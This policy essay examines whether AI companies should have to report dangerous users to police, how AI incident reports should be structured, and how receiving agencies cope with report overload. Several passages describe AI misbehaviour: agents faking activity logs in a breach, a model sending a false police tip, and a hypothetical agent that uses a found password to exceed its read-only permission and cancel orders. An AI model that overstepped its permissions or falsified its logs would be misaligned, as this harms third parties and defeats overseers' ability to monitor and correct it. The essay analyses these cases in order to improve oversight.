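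### How many reported users would be dangerous

Whatever test a legislature chooses, the rarity of attackers limits how accurate the reports can be. In an invented example, an AI company has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its classifier flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else, which gives 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Human reviewers then keep 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. The company reports 72 planners and about 1,000 harmless people, so 6.7% of the people it reports are planning an attack.

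Multiplying odds gives the same answer and makes each number's contribution easier to see:

odds that a report is true = (planners / other users) × (*r*₁ / *f*₁) × (*r*₂ / *f*₂).

*r*₁ and *f*₁ are the shares of planners and of harmless users that the classifier flags, and *r*₂ and *f*₂ are the shares of true and false flags that reviewers keep. The classifier multiplies the odds by 900 and the reviewers by another 80. But the odds start at one in a million, so they end at 0.072, or 72 true reports for every 1,000 false ones. The table changes one number at a time.

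| Change | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 planners instead of 100 | 720 | 1,000 | 41.9% |
| 10 planners | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Classifier flags 0.01% of harmless users | 72 | 100 | 41.9% |
| Classifier flags 1% of harmless users | 72 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 72 | 100 | 41.9% |
| Reviewers keep 5% of false flags | 72 | 5,000 | 1.4% |
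| Classifier flags every planner | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Reviewers keep every true flag | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

Catching more planners hardly improves precision, because the company already catches most of them. Cutting false alarms improves it far more. The number of users affects precision only if the proportion of planners changes with it. A company with ten times as many users and ten times as many planners would send ten times as many reports, with the same precision.

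Two of the example's assumptions favor the company. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per user is hard to achieve over a long period. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of *conversations* at random, and each user had 100 conversations a year, it would flag about 9.5 million harmless people. The reviewers' 80-fold improvement may also be too high, because the classifier has already removed the obviously harmless cases and the reviewers have to judge the rest from much the same text.

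Review itself is affordable. At ten minutes a flag, checking 100,000 flags takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year.

OpenAI seems to be far more selective than the company in the example. ChatGPT has roughly 700 million weekly users, judging by the figures OpenAI has published on users in mental distress. At the example's rates, they would lead to about 7,500 reports. Even if those were spread over a year, the quarterly number would be about nine times the 200 or so reports that OpenAI made in the third quarter. OpenAI may be passing on fewer false alarms, missing more planners, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of reports alone.

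Suppose one true report in ten prevents an attack. The 72 true reports then prevent about seven attacks and, at a precision of 6.7%, the police look into about 140 harmless people for each attack prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on how intrusive the police checks are.

### Arguments about a legal duty

Without a duty to report, a private company decides alone whether the police learn of a possible killer. Its interests may conflict with the public's, particularly if its chatbot helped the user or if it fears a reputation for informing on customers. Each company may also set its own threshold for reporting, which is one reason to want the national rules that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for. Supporters of a duty can add that failing to report an attacker is worse than reporting a harmless user, because a missed attack kills people, while most unnecessary reports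 take up some police time and distress an innocent person.

Canadian law requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. Diab doubts that these precedents apply to AI companies. An AI company has to infer a person's future behaviour from fragments of text, and users constantly write violent language for crime novels and video-game scenarios, or just to vent. Health professionals find such threats hard to assess even when they know the person's psychiatric history and access to weapons, and an AI company usually knows neither.

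But the company does not have to complete the assessment itself. Before Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the firearms and the hospital stays, and OpenAI had the conversations. A report would have brought the two together. If, for illustration, police records contained a serious warning sign for half of the 72 planners in the example and for 2% of the 1,000 harmless people, a records check would pick out 36 planners and 20 harmless people, a precision of 64%.

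This reply has limits. The other 36 planners have no such record, so the police would have to leave them alone or investigate them along with 980 harmless people. The check also requires the user's real name, which many AI companies do not have. The police at Tumbler Ridge already had a lot of information, so Diab can reasonably doubt that one more item would have changed the outcome.

Diab also expects that a duty to report would lead companies to report ambiguous conversations to protect themselves. A large penalty for missed cases should have this effect by lowering the cut-off for filing, and the growth in bank reports gives his prediction some support. A legislature could limit the effect by punishing a company only if it ignored a case its own staff had judged serious. Some commentators would instead send reports to an independent triage body, but Diab objects that this would still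 depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations.

He also worries that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think a remark could bring the police. He does not measure this effect, and some of it probably exists already, because OpenAI reads flagged conversations and refers users to the authorities without any legal duty to do so. A narrow, published test for reporting might reassure users more than a company's flexible criteria do. A duty to report based on a test as broad as the one in section 58 would probably reassure them less.

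Geist objects on privacy grounds. He distinguishes rules on what a chatbot produces, which he regards as normal AI regulation, from rules that make a company monitor what its users say. He fears that the second kind would spread to e-mail, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. One answer is that a chatbot, unlike an e-mail service, takes part in the conversation and may help with the user's plan. Bill C-34 also excludes private messaging features. Lawmakers can therefore limit monitoring rules to chatbots, although later lawmakers could extend them.

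Geist wanted companies to publish their referral standards and yearly totals instead of having a duty to report. Uniform rules would come later if those standards proved too strict. Section 58 comes close to this proposal. It would let the public criticise a bad standard before a tragedy, but it would not make a company change the standard. Geist also argues that OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them. By his account it did, so the remaining complaint is about the standard itself.

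Some critics think even disclosure goes too far. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will take section 58 as encouragement to hand over sensitive chats that the police might otherwise need a judge's permission to see. Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

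The direct incentive to over-report is weak, because section 58 sets no minimum number of referrals. Reputational pressure could be stronger. After an attack, a company whose published plan showed no notifications would look negligent, but a more eager company's plan would not show how many harmless people it had reported. Requiring companies to publish the known outcomes of their referrals would make this pressure less one-sided.

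Diab prefers voluntary standards, which governments would negotiate with each major AI company. OpenAI's new procedures show that this can work within weeks, without a statute. But OpenAI agreed to them after eight deaths and a threat of regulation, and its promises don't bind other companies.

### Choosing the trigger

If a legislature does impose a duty to report, it could require the danger to be imminent. That suits emergencies where the police can act the same day. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) sets a similar test for government requests made without legal process, allowing the company to hand over data in an emergency if it sincerely believes that somebody could die or be badly hurt. But requiring imminence before a company warns the police would exclude people who plan for months, as the Tumbler Ridge case suggests.

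Imminence could instead determine how soon a company must report. A company would phone the police at once about an attack planned for tonight and send a written report within days about one that seems further off. The SAR rule for banks works similarly.

A named target gives the police someone to protect and helps distinguish a plan from general anger. In the Brazilian case, the named target was the farmer's son. But a person who wants to kill strangers may name only a place, or nothing, so a rule that required a named target would miss many mass attacks.

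Signs of capability include access to a weapon, a purchase, and a visit to the intended site. They help distinguish preparation from fantasy, but the company sees only what the user types, so their absence from a conversation is weak evidence that the user is not dangerous. In Tumbler Ridge, the police, rather than the company, knew about the firearms.

A duty to report might apply when a user expresses a serious intention to kill or badly injure someone and the conversation also contains a target, a date or some preparation. Requiring at least one of these details would exclude most fiction and venting. It would still miss careful planners, and users who learned the rule could avoid triggering it.

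A legislature must also choose between a duty based on actual knowledge and a duty to search. Under an actual-knowledge rule, a company only has to report what its staff have found. The rule would have applied to OpenAI in June 2025, if the conversations met the test, because employees had read and discussed them. But a company can reduce its obligations under this rule by monitoring less. A duty to search prevents that, but it makes the company inspect everyone's conversations on the government's behalf, the outcome Geist and Diab most want to avoid.

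A compromise would require a company to decide whether to tell the police whenever it bans an account for violence, and to record its reasons, as banks do when they investigate an alert and choose not to file. The ban is a sensible time to decide because the company can't see what the user does afterward. Companies already make these bans, so the rule would not require new monitoring, although a company might ban fewer people to avoid the paperwork.

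### Biological, cyber and fraud misuse

Section 58 covers only death and serious injury, so it leaves out most fraud and many cyberattacks. But no single test would work well for all kinds of misuse.

Biological weapons could do so much harm that a weaker suspicion can justify a report. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a user is preparing an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is ten deaths, compared with 0.8 for a one in ten chance of an attack that would kill eight. A company should not need a named target or a date before it reports. It could report a user who makes a determined attempt to get dangerous practical help, especially one who disguises the purpose or keeps trying to get around refusals.

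This reasoning needs a limit, because nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably and many biologists ask alarming questions for good reasons. A company could first ask the user about their work and institution. It should also check for related accounts, since a careful user could split a project among several so that each looks like coursework. Local police would struggle to judge such a report, so it should go to an agency that employs biologists.

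In cyber misuse, the company may see the crime itself and not just talk of it. If a user directs an AI agent to break into a network, the logs show which systems it attacked and how, but they may not show whether the owner had hired the user to test those systems. The company can ask for proof of permission or contact the owner, who also needs a warning most urgently. It is best for each report to cover a whole campaign, including the accounts, tools, internet addresses and victims involved.

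Detecting fraud depends even more on patterns. OpenAI found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to run a fake dating service that targeted Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Reuters (Sophia, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional text and advertisements. An advertisement for a dating service looks harmless, so a reviewer who saw only one account might reasonably close the case.

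Links between accounts can rule out coincidence without showing deceit. Suppose one account in 100 writes advertisements for dating services, and five accounts that share a payment card all do so. The chance that five unrelated accounts would all do so is one in ten billion, but these accounts are plainly related, and their owner could be a marketing agency. The company still needs evidence of deceit, such as messages in which the user poses as a lawyer or a US law enforcement officer, as other accounts in OpenAI's investigation did.

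Filing one report for each network of accounts would also keep the volume down. Otherwise, a scam with 50 accounts would produce 50 thin reports, none of which described the scheme. Speed also matters, because a bank can sometimes stop a payment if it learns of the fraud in time.

Some coordinated misuse may not be a crime. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a group of accounts that promoted a fake research institute based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work. Publishing the findings let journalists, other platforms and the scholars whose work had been copied respond. OpenAI had already disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.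 A network that divides its work among several AI companies is harder to detect, since each company sees only some of the accounts and may have too little evidence to act until they compare what they know.

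## What a report must contain

A bank can file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on time, about the right customer, and still tell investigators very little. The Treasury inspector general's audit *The Universal Suspicious Activity Report and Electronic Filing Have Helped Data Quality* (2018) covers more than 1.75 million SARs that FinCEN received in the year to April 2014. It checked 39 of the 42 fields that FinCEN regards as critical and found at least one error in 33.5% of the reports.

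Many of the errors were blank fields. About 21,000 reports left out the amount of money, and 2,510 left out the type of suspicious activity, even though the filer must have known it. Other fields contained useless information. In 135,152 reports, the filer chose "other" as the type of activity and then described it in words that FinCEN prohibits or considers inadequate. One institution spelled its own name 85 different ways across 12,654 reports, so a user of the database would struggle even to count that institution's reports.

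The 33.5% figure probably overstates the problem. The most common fault, found in 173,004 reports, was indicating that a branch was involved without giving its details, which FinCEN considered minor. An earlier audit had found errors in 59% of reports after checking only 17 fields. The two results are not directly comparable, but the auditors thought quality had improved.

Part of the improvement may have come from the online form, which rejected most blanks. About 21% of the reports typed into the form had errors, compared with 38% of those sent in bulk files, which FinCEN accepted even with blanks. The two groups contained different kinds of firms, so the form may not explain the whole difference. Until July 2016, however, filers could get past 11 of the form's critical fields by pressing the space bar.

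The audit did not cover the narrative, where the bank explains its suspicion in its own words. A bank can fill in this section without saying anything useful. For example, "The activity is inconsistent with the customer's profile and has no apparent lawful purpose" would fit almost any SAR, because it only restates the legal test. An investigator needs to know what the customer normally does, what changed, who received the money and what explanation the bank considered.

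Investigators also have practical needs that a form's designers can miss. FinCEN's 2006 revision, which its computers could not handle, replaced the name of an employee who knew the case with a contact office, to protect the employee if the report leaked. It also removed the box that showed whether the bank had already contacted a law enforcement agency. Investigators told GAO that the first change would make it harder to reach someone with personal knowledge of the case, and that they used the box to avoid duplicating or endangering other investigations. Some had no chance to object until FinCEN published its proposals for public comment.

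Transmission can make even a well-prepared report hard to read. Some teams that reviewed 1,000 or more suspicious activity reports (SARs) a month received them entirely in capital letters. When a bank had put transactions in a table, the teams saw lines of text without columns or headings.

### Nine fields and the decisions they serve

A field belongs in an AI incident report if the answer could change what a reader does next. Nine fields meet this test.

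| Field | What the developer states | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Name, version, settings and latest change | Which deployments to check or suspend |
| Permissions | The task, tools, accounts and limits the operator set | Whether to correct the system or its instructions |
| Actions | What the system did, with times | Whom to notify, and which laws apply |
| Discovery | Who noticed, how and after how long | Whether to search for undetected cases |
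| Harm and possible harm | Who suffered what, and what could have happened | How urgently to respond |
| Failed safeguards | Which protections worked and which did not | What to repair |
| Containment | What the company has stopped or reversed | Whether to intervene now |
| Uncertainty | What the company does not know, and when it expects to | When to ask again |
| Exposure elsewhere | Models, tools or components that others also use | Whom else to warn |

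A report needs separate fields for what the AI system was permitted to do and what it did. If an agent deletes a customer's files, a reader cannot tell what went wrong without knowing whether the customer had asked the agent to tidy the folder or only to read it.

The version number alone may not identify the system. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation to a US government workshop, explains that failures depend closely on where a system runs and what data it uses. Retraining, new data or even the response to an earlier incident can introduce a fault. Turri suggests linking incident reports to public registries of AI systems. A registration number would also prevent the problem of 85 spellings.

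A report must include how the company discovered the incident, because this helps readers judge whether the company would notice similar ones. A monitor that raised an alarm within a minute would probably catch a repeat, but if someone outside the company reported the incident three weeks later, there may be other cases that nobody has noticed.

### The EU, OECD and CSET lists

The European Commission published a draft reporting template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), in September 2025. A template for general-purpose models followed on 4 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). It matches the Code of Practice's nine items of information, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists.

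The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a list of 29 criteria for AI incident reports, meant for use across borders. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) chose them from 88 candidates in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out another list, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

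| Field | EU draft for high-risk systems | EU list for general-purpose models | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Name, software version, registration number | The model involved | Optional | Technical documents on the system, model and training data |
| Permissions | Intended purpose only | None | Level of autonomy, optional | Purpose only |
| Actions | One open text box | Chain of events, then the model's inputs and outputs | Description | Technical and other causes |
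| Discovery | Time of detection, initial reporter | None | Submitter's connection to the incident | Name of the reporter |
| Harm and possible harm | Type, effects, number of users affected | Harm and victims | Type and severity, including hazards | Type, seven severity factors, near misses |
| Failed safeguards | None | In the analysis of causes | None | Safeguards in place beforehand |
| Containment | Remedial action | Action taken or planned | Optional | Response to the incident |
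| Uncertainty | Further investigation planned | A note of missing information | None | None |
| Exposure elsewhere | None | Related patterns and near misses | None | Number of people affected only |

None of the four has a field for whether other developers share the weakness. This is a serious omission, because warning other companies is one of the few things an authority can do within hours.

Only seven of the OECD's criteria are mandatory, and the name of the AI system is not among them. A valid report could therefore describe a serious incident without identifying the product. The OECD left the name optional so that anyone can submit a report, including victims who may not know which system harmed them. Perset and colleagues say that national authorities can make more criteria mandatory, and they should do so for reports from developers. The OECD's selection method may also explain some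 gaps. It included ten criteria because they appeared in at least three of four existing frameworks. Those frameworks include a database of product recalls and two collections of AI incidents that draw heavily on the news, and journalists seldom know which safeguard failed.

The EU's draft form for high-risk systems has separate boxes for each organisation's street, street number and PO box, but only one box for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. A company could complete nearly all of the form without explaining the incident.

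CSET's list is the strongest on harm. Dixon and Frase include how long the harm lasted, whether anyone can repair it and whether the people affected could opt out. They also separate technical causes from others, such as misuse, which helps to distinguish accidents from deliberate harm. But the technical documents they would require mostly describe a system as its developer designed it, so a developer could attach all of them without saying what the system did during the incident.

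For incidents involving agents, the EU's list for general-purpose models comes closest to what a report must contain. It covers the inputs, the outputs and the safeguards that failed or were bypassed, but not the agent's permissions.

A common list makes reports easier to combine. CSET warned in an earlier paper that inconsistent data become meaningless when added up. The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance that reporting for high-risk systems is meant to align with the OECD framework wherever possible. This should make counts easier to compare between countries, as long as authorities treat the OECD's seven mandatory criteria as a minimum.

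### Alert, account and analysis

A company cannot complete all nine fields in the first hour, and the most urgent decisions do not require them. Under staged reporting, the company files a short alert first, then a fuller account, and finally an analysis of causes.

The alert should let the authority decide whether to act today. It needs to include the name of the system, what it did, whether it has stopped, who may be in danger, and the phone number of someone who knows the case. In the second report, the company fills in as many of the remaining fields as it can. The last report explains why the incident happened, which may require engineers to rerun the system under the same conditions.

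The Code of Practice follows this pattern for general-purpose models. The first report covers seven of the nine items, including the chain of events and any recommendations to the authorities. That is a lot to write while engineers are still shutting an agent down, but act legal explains that a company can record which information it lacks. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report adds the cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses. A company can also include similar incidents in its report on the first one, which limits the volume of reports.

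Each report must show which incident it belongs to and what stage it has reached. Banks often failed to do this. Of the SARs in the inspector general's audit, 105,099 lacked the number of the earlier report they continued or corrected, and another 13,719 had an invalid one. A reader may then mistake an update for a new case. An AI authority could avoid this by issuing an incident number with the first alert and filling it in on every later form.

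The EU draft template for high-risk systems has a field for the report's stage, and one option is a final report on a "non-reportable incident", with the reasons. This makes it less risky to report early, because a company has a normal way to close the case if the incident turns out not to be reportable. act legal suggests that the template for general-purpose models has no clear field for the stage.

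Early accounts will contain mistakes, so updates should mark what has changed instead of replacing the old text. If a company reports on Monday that its agent reached no outside systems and on Friday that it reached three, the reader needs to see both statements, partly to judge how far to trust the company's monitoring.

### Logs and the agent's operator

The final analysis depends on records that, as act legal explains, are often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip its model sent to the Philadelphia police, by which time a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine.

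GovAI proposes measures to preserve logs and to trace an agent to its operator. The alert could state which logs the company has saved and for what dates. The company should keep the copies where the agent cannot reach them, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face breach. The alert could also include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. An investigator who obtains the logs months later can recompute the hash to check that the files have not changed.

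Keeping every log would create a privacy problem, because logs contain customers' conversations. A company could keep records of its agents' actions on outside systems, such as commands and web requests, for longer than the text of ordinary chats.

The victim of an agent often sees only a cloud provider's internet address, which does not show who was running the agent. If the system running the agent attached an identifier to each request, the victim could find it in its own records and pass it to the authority, which would ask the developer to look up the session and the customer behind it. The surrounding software should add the identifier, since an agent that is hiding its actions might leave it out. Someone running an open-weight model on private hardware could still remove it.

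### What a misuse report should leave out

An incident report can usually omit the user's identity, but in a misuse report it may be the most important fact, and the personal data need much more care.

Whoever receives a misuse report has to decide whether a person is dangerous and how to find them. The report should therefore include the account details the company holds and mark which ones the company has verified. It should quote the messages that caused concern, with dates and enough of the surrounding conversation to show their meaning, including the chatbot's replies. Without those replies, nobody can tell whether the user or the chatbot proposed a plan. The lawyer for the Brazilian farmer objected that investigators had received only one side of the conversation. Investigators wanted to keep a box on the SAR form showing whether the filer has already contacted the police, and that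 box would be just as useful here.

The company should also include evidence that points towards innocence. If the user said in an earlier message that the scene was for a novel, leaving this out would make the report misleading.

The rest of the account should normally stay with the company, which can preserve it in case investigators obtain legal authority to see it. That includes unrelated conversations about health, religion, politics or sex, and the names of other people unless they may be victims, accomplices or witnesses. A medical detail belongs in the report only if it bears directly on the danger, such as when a user describes a plan to poison a relative's medicine. The company also should not send an unexplained risk score, because a police officer cannot interpret "0.93" and may give it too much weight.

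### One incident, two reports

Suppose an AI agent that was matching invoices for a chain of clinics found a password and used it to enter a supplier's ordering system. The developer could write this:

> On 12 May, our AI agent showed unexpected behaviour while working for a business customer. We acted promptly as soon as we learned of the matter. We have no evidence of significant harm. We take safety extremely seriously, have strengthened our safeguards and are continuing to investigate.

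Or it could write this:

> On 12 May, Agent R (version 4.1, with file access and a web browser) was matching invoices for a chain of clinics. It had permission to read one folder but not to change anything. At 14:05 it found a supplier's password in a spreadsheet, logged in to the supplier's ordering system and cancelled 14 orders as duplicates. Three were not duplicates, including one for saline that a clinic needs by 16 May. The supplier phoned us on 14 May. Our monitoring had raised no alert. The open-source filter that should have hidden the password does not scan spreadsheets, and other developers use it too. We have switched off the agent's browser. The supplier has changed the password and restored two of the three orders, but not the one for saline. We do not know whether the agent used passwords in 212 other sessions with the same settings. We will finish checking on 17 May. We have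 saved all logs since 1 May. The engineer leading the investigation is available day and night on the number below.

Every sentence in the first version could be true. The company may well have acted promptly once it knew, but it didn't find out for two days, until the supplier phoned.

| Decision for the authority | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone need help now? | No way to tell | Yes, the clinic needs its saline |
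| Should it warn other developers? | No way to tell | Yes, those that use the same filter |
| Should it press for the agent's suspension? | No basis for deciding | Probably not yet, since the browser is off |
| When should it ask for more? | No date | 17 May |
| Did the company's monitoring work? | The wording suggests so | No |

The second version takes about a minute to read, and a company could write it within a day of the supplier's call. It does not contain a full analysis of causes. The engineers may still have to find out why the agent used the password when its instructions allowed it only to read.

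### The price of a complete report

Requiring more information in a report raises the cost of filing, so guilt must be more likely before filing is worthwhile. If gathering the extra facts took $300 more work for the bank in the earlier example, the lowest chance of guilt worth reporting would rise from 0.4% to 1%.

Requiring specific facts in a report has an advantage over charging a flat filing fee, because it adds little work for a firm that has already investigated the case. A firm that wants to forward a raw alert has to investigate first, and sometimes it will find an innocent explanation and not file.

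The work of preparing a report can also discourage companies from reporting incidents, which is a problem because they already tend to stay silent. For a serious incident, the work adds little to the cost of exposure, but for a near miss it can determine whether the company reports at all. In the earlier example, the expected penalty for hiding a near miss was only $10,000. A full analysis of causes alone could cost more than that, so near misses need a shorter form.

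A more general objection is that demanding complete reports delays urgent ones. FinCEN officials made this argument to the inspector general's auditors, saying that imperfect SARs still help investigators and that rejecting a whole batch over a few errors could deprive law enforcement of valuable and timely leads. The auditors agreed that FinCEN should not reject a batch for a few errors in address fields. The case for accepting an incomplete alert is even stronger when an AI agent is still operating uncontrolled in someone's network.

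Staged reporting addresses much of this objection. The authority accepts any alert that identifies the system and the danger, and requires the missing facts later. It must then follow up with companies that don't supply them. Treasury OIG found that FinCEN had no procedure to make sure filers resubmitted faulty reports when told to. If an AI authority also lacked such a procedure, companies would learn that they could file alerts and never complete them.

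Some facts will stay unknown however hard the company looks. SAR filers can tick a box to mark many fields "unknown", which is better than forcing them to guess. But this option also lets a lazy filer avoid the work, so a form could ask what the company did to find out.

### When AI writes the report

A long, detailed narrative used to be weak evidence that somebody had spent time on a case, but a language model can now produce one in seconds from a customer's account data. The first sample report above could grow to three pages on the company's commitment to safety, its review procedures and the general nature of AI agents without telling the authority about the saline.

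Drafting with a language model also removes much of the effort that required content demands. If the form has a box for alternative explanations, a model will supply some, whether or not anyone considered them. It may also state a guess as a fact or invent a detail that makes the account more coherent. Because the prose is fluent, these errors are harder to notice than the space-bar entries in the SAR database.

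AI could still improve many reports by spelling the filer's name consistently and flagging missing branch addresses and conflicting dates. CSET recommended exploring automated collection of technical and contextual information. Software could copy the version number, permissions and sequence of actions directly from the logs, which would save work and give filers less room to write a flattering summary.

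A report should be judged by whether a reader can check its contents. "The agent accessed an external system" is hard to test, while "at 14:05 the agent logged in to the supplier's ordering system" can be compared with the supplier's records. Each important statement should cite a log entry, a message or a named witness. The report should separate what the company observed from what it inferred, and an employee who has read the evidence should confirm both. A word limit on the free text would also help, with supporting records attached separately.

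A model can invent references too, but somebody can check them. Suppose a report contains ten checkable facts, three of them false. An authority that checked two at random would find at least one false statement 53% of the time, and checking three would raise this to 71%. But for many AI incidents, only the developer holds the records, so the authority can check those reports only if it has the power to ask for the logs and the developer has kept them.

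## How the receiving agency sorts reports, and what overload does

Suppose an agency has enough staff to read 1,000 reports a month. At first, companies send exactly 1,000, of which 100 concern a real danger, and the staff find all 100. Then the companies grow more cautious and send 10,000 a month, of which 110 concern a real danger. The staff still read 1,000, picked at random, and find about 11 of the 110, which is about 89 fewer than before even though the companies reported ten more.

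If *R* out of *N* reports are real and the agency can read *C* of them, then whenever *N* is larger than *C* it finds on average

real cases found = *R* × *C* / *N*.

Extra reports reduce the number of real cases the agency finds unless real cases grow as fast as the total number of reports. In the example, the companies would have to include 1,000 real cases among the 10,000 reports for the agency to keep finding 100.

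Reading reports in order of arrival would not help. The agency would start the second month with 9,000 unread reports, so a report filed then would wait nine months to be read. After a year the backlog would be 108,000 reports, or nine years' work.

### Sorting and searching

The calculation assumes staff cannot tell a strong report from a weak one before reading it. If software or a quick first look can rank the reports, the agency recovers much of the loss.

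| How staff choose 1,000 of the 10,000 reports | Real cases found |
|---|---|
| At random | 11 |
| From a ranking with half of the real cases in the top 1,000 | 55 |
| From a ranking with 80% of them in the top 1,000 | 88 |
| From a ranking with 91% of them in the top 1,000 | 100 |

The ranking has to be very good just to match what the agency achieved with a tenth of the reports. The companies could help by marking the 1,000 reports they would have sent anyway, so that staff could read those first and find the original 100.

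Another way to avoid the problem is to have officers search the database by name. Suppose the police already suspect 30% of the dangerous people. A search for a suspect finds the report on them no matter how many other reports the database holds, so the police find 30 people in the small pile and 33 in the large one. For this purpose the extra reports help slightly, although they also produce more false matches. The police miss the other 77 people in the large pile because nobody knows to search for them.

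Reports about a planned attack are closest to random reading. Somebody has to read them within hours, the police may never have heard of the user, and many will look alike because each contains a few violent messages. Reports about fraud and hacking are better suited to a searchable database, since they contain payment cards, web domains and internet addresses that may turn up in another investigation. Incident reports are probably still few enough for an agency to read every one. A duty to report near misses could change that, but searching would help there too, for example by finding every earlier failure of the same safeguard.

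### FinCEN and FINTRAC

FinCEN leaves most of the sorting to the agencies that search its database. In fiscal 2025 it provided about 540 analytical reports to police and other users, according to FinCEN, or one for every 8,900 SARs that firms filed. The year before, it provided nearly 400, and more than 12,000 officials at 432 agencies could search the data, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. This arrangement creates no queue, and the detective who knows the case decides which reports matter. But a report about someone nobody is investigating may go unread, and thousands of officials can look up people who haven't been accused of anything in court.

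Canada puts an intermediary between the banks and the police. Firms report to FINTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit, whose analysts decide what to pass on. The agency operates at arm's length from the police and answers to the finance minister, according to FINTRAC's *Quarterly financial report for the quarter ended June 30, 2026* (2026). In the year to March 2025, it made 2,730 separate disclosures, drawing on 511,480 transaction reports, according to its *2024–25 Annual Report*.

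Even here, most disclosures (1,771, or 65%) came after law enforcement had given FINTRAC information about an investigation. Only 622, or 23%, were proactive, meaning that FINTRAC pointed out people or networks the police might not have known about. Proactive disclosures contained about 19 transaction reports each, compared with about 240 in those that law enforcement had prompted. An analyst who starts with a name can collect everything connected to it without first having to notice a pattern.

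FINTRAC's arrangement protects privacy better than FinCEN's because the police do not see the reports FINTRAC's analysts hold back, but it also makes the analysts a bottleneck. When reports concern people nobody yet suspects, the overload calculation applies in full to the analysts, unless their software can find the patterns.

### The CyberTipline

The best existing model for misuse reports may be the CyberTipline, which US online platforms use to report their own users. Federal law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material there once they become aware of it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that gets about two-thirds of its income from government, runs the system. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is, and sometimes who the child is, and forwards the report to the right police force, which in the United States is often one of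 61 regional task forces.

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study of this process, draws on three days at NCMEC's headquarters and interviews with 66 people, including police officers, platform employees, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023. About 909,000 went to the regional task forces and 2.1 million to US federal agencies. A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about eight every working day. It can take several subpoenas to establish which police force has jurisdiction.

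The researchers concluded that volume was only part of the problem. Two reports may each describe a person who uploaded one image, with nothing to show that investigating one will lead nowhere and investigating the other will uncover a child whom the uploader is abusing. One tip about a single image led to the arrest of five people, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer told the researchers that many big cases had come from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. Ranking such reports may therefore work little better than choosing at random.

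Platforms make reports harder to sort by leaving fields blank or filling them in wrongly. Some illegal images circulate as memes, which people share out of outrage or as a bad joke, and platforms must report these too. The form has a box for suspected memes, but platforms often don't tick it, so officers spend time closing cases that nobody would prosecute.

Another box records whether the platform's staff have viewed the file. If they have not, NCMEC does not open it, and the police may need a warrant to do so. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* traces this to a 2021 appeals court ruling. Many platforms file automatically when an image matches a known one, partly to spare their staff from looking at it. These reports are quick to send but can take the police much longer to assess. US reports about chatbot users could lead to similar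 disputes over warrants if companies filed them without a human reading the conversation.

In 2016, another appeals court held that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. If NCMEC told platforms what to look for, a court might treat the platforms' searches of users' files as warrantless government searches and exclude the evidence. NCMEC is therefore reluctant to publish advice on good reporting. An employee of a platform new to the system told the researchers that it was best to over-report, then asked them whether that was right.

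Interviews can show why officers struggle, but not how many abusers the police miss. The officers also disagreed about the quality of the reports. One in a local department called 90% of his reports "garbage", while another, in a department with more resources, thought very few were useless. NCMEC judged 49% of the 2022 reports actionable. The rest lacked information or concerned images that many people had already reported.

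*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that reports rose steadily over a decade, largely in step with the number of social media accounts, so the growth in volume does not prove that abuse has increased sharply. AI companies should likewise expect the number of reports to double if chatbot use doubles and nothing else changes.

Some of the problems have eased since the study. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) described several key improvements within about three months. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, requires platforms to keep reported material for a year. The earlier minimum was 90 days, and the police had often not reached a report by then. AOC Safe Environment's *The CyberTipline* notes that the act also deals with the liability of cloud companies that work for NCMEC. This should make it easier for NCMEC to use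 modern software.

NCMEC also began to let platforms bundle reports about the same viral image. It counted 20.5 million reports in 2024, covering 29.2 million incidents. Bundling explains more than half of the fall from 36.2 million. The rest was a drop in reported incidents, which may partly reflect the spread of encrypted messaging, because encryption prevents platforms from seeing content they would otherwise report.

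### NASA's two readers

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff. According to NASA, two analysts read each report within three working days. They look first for hazards that need an immediate warning, such as a confusing runway sign, and alert whoever can fix them. They also combine reports of the same event into one record.

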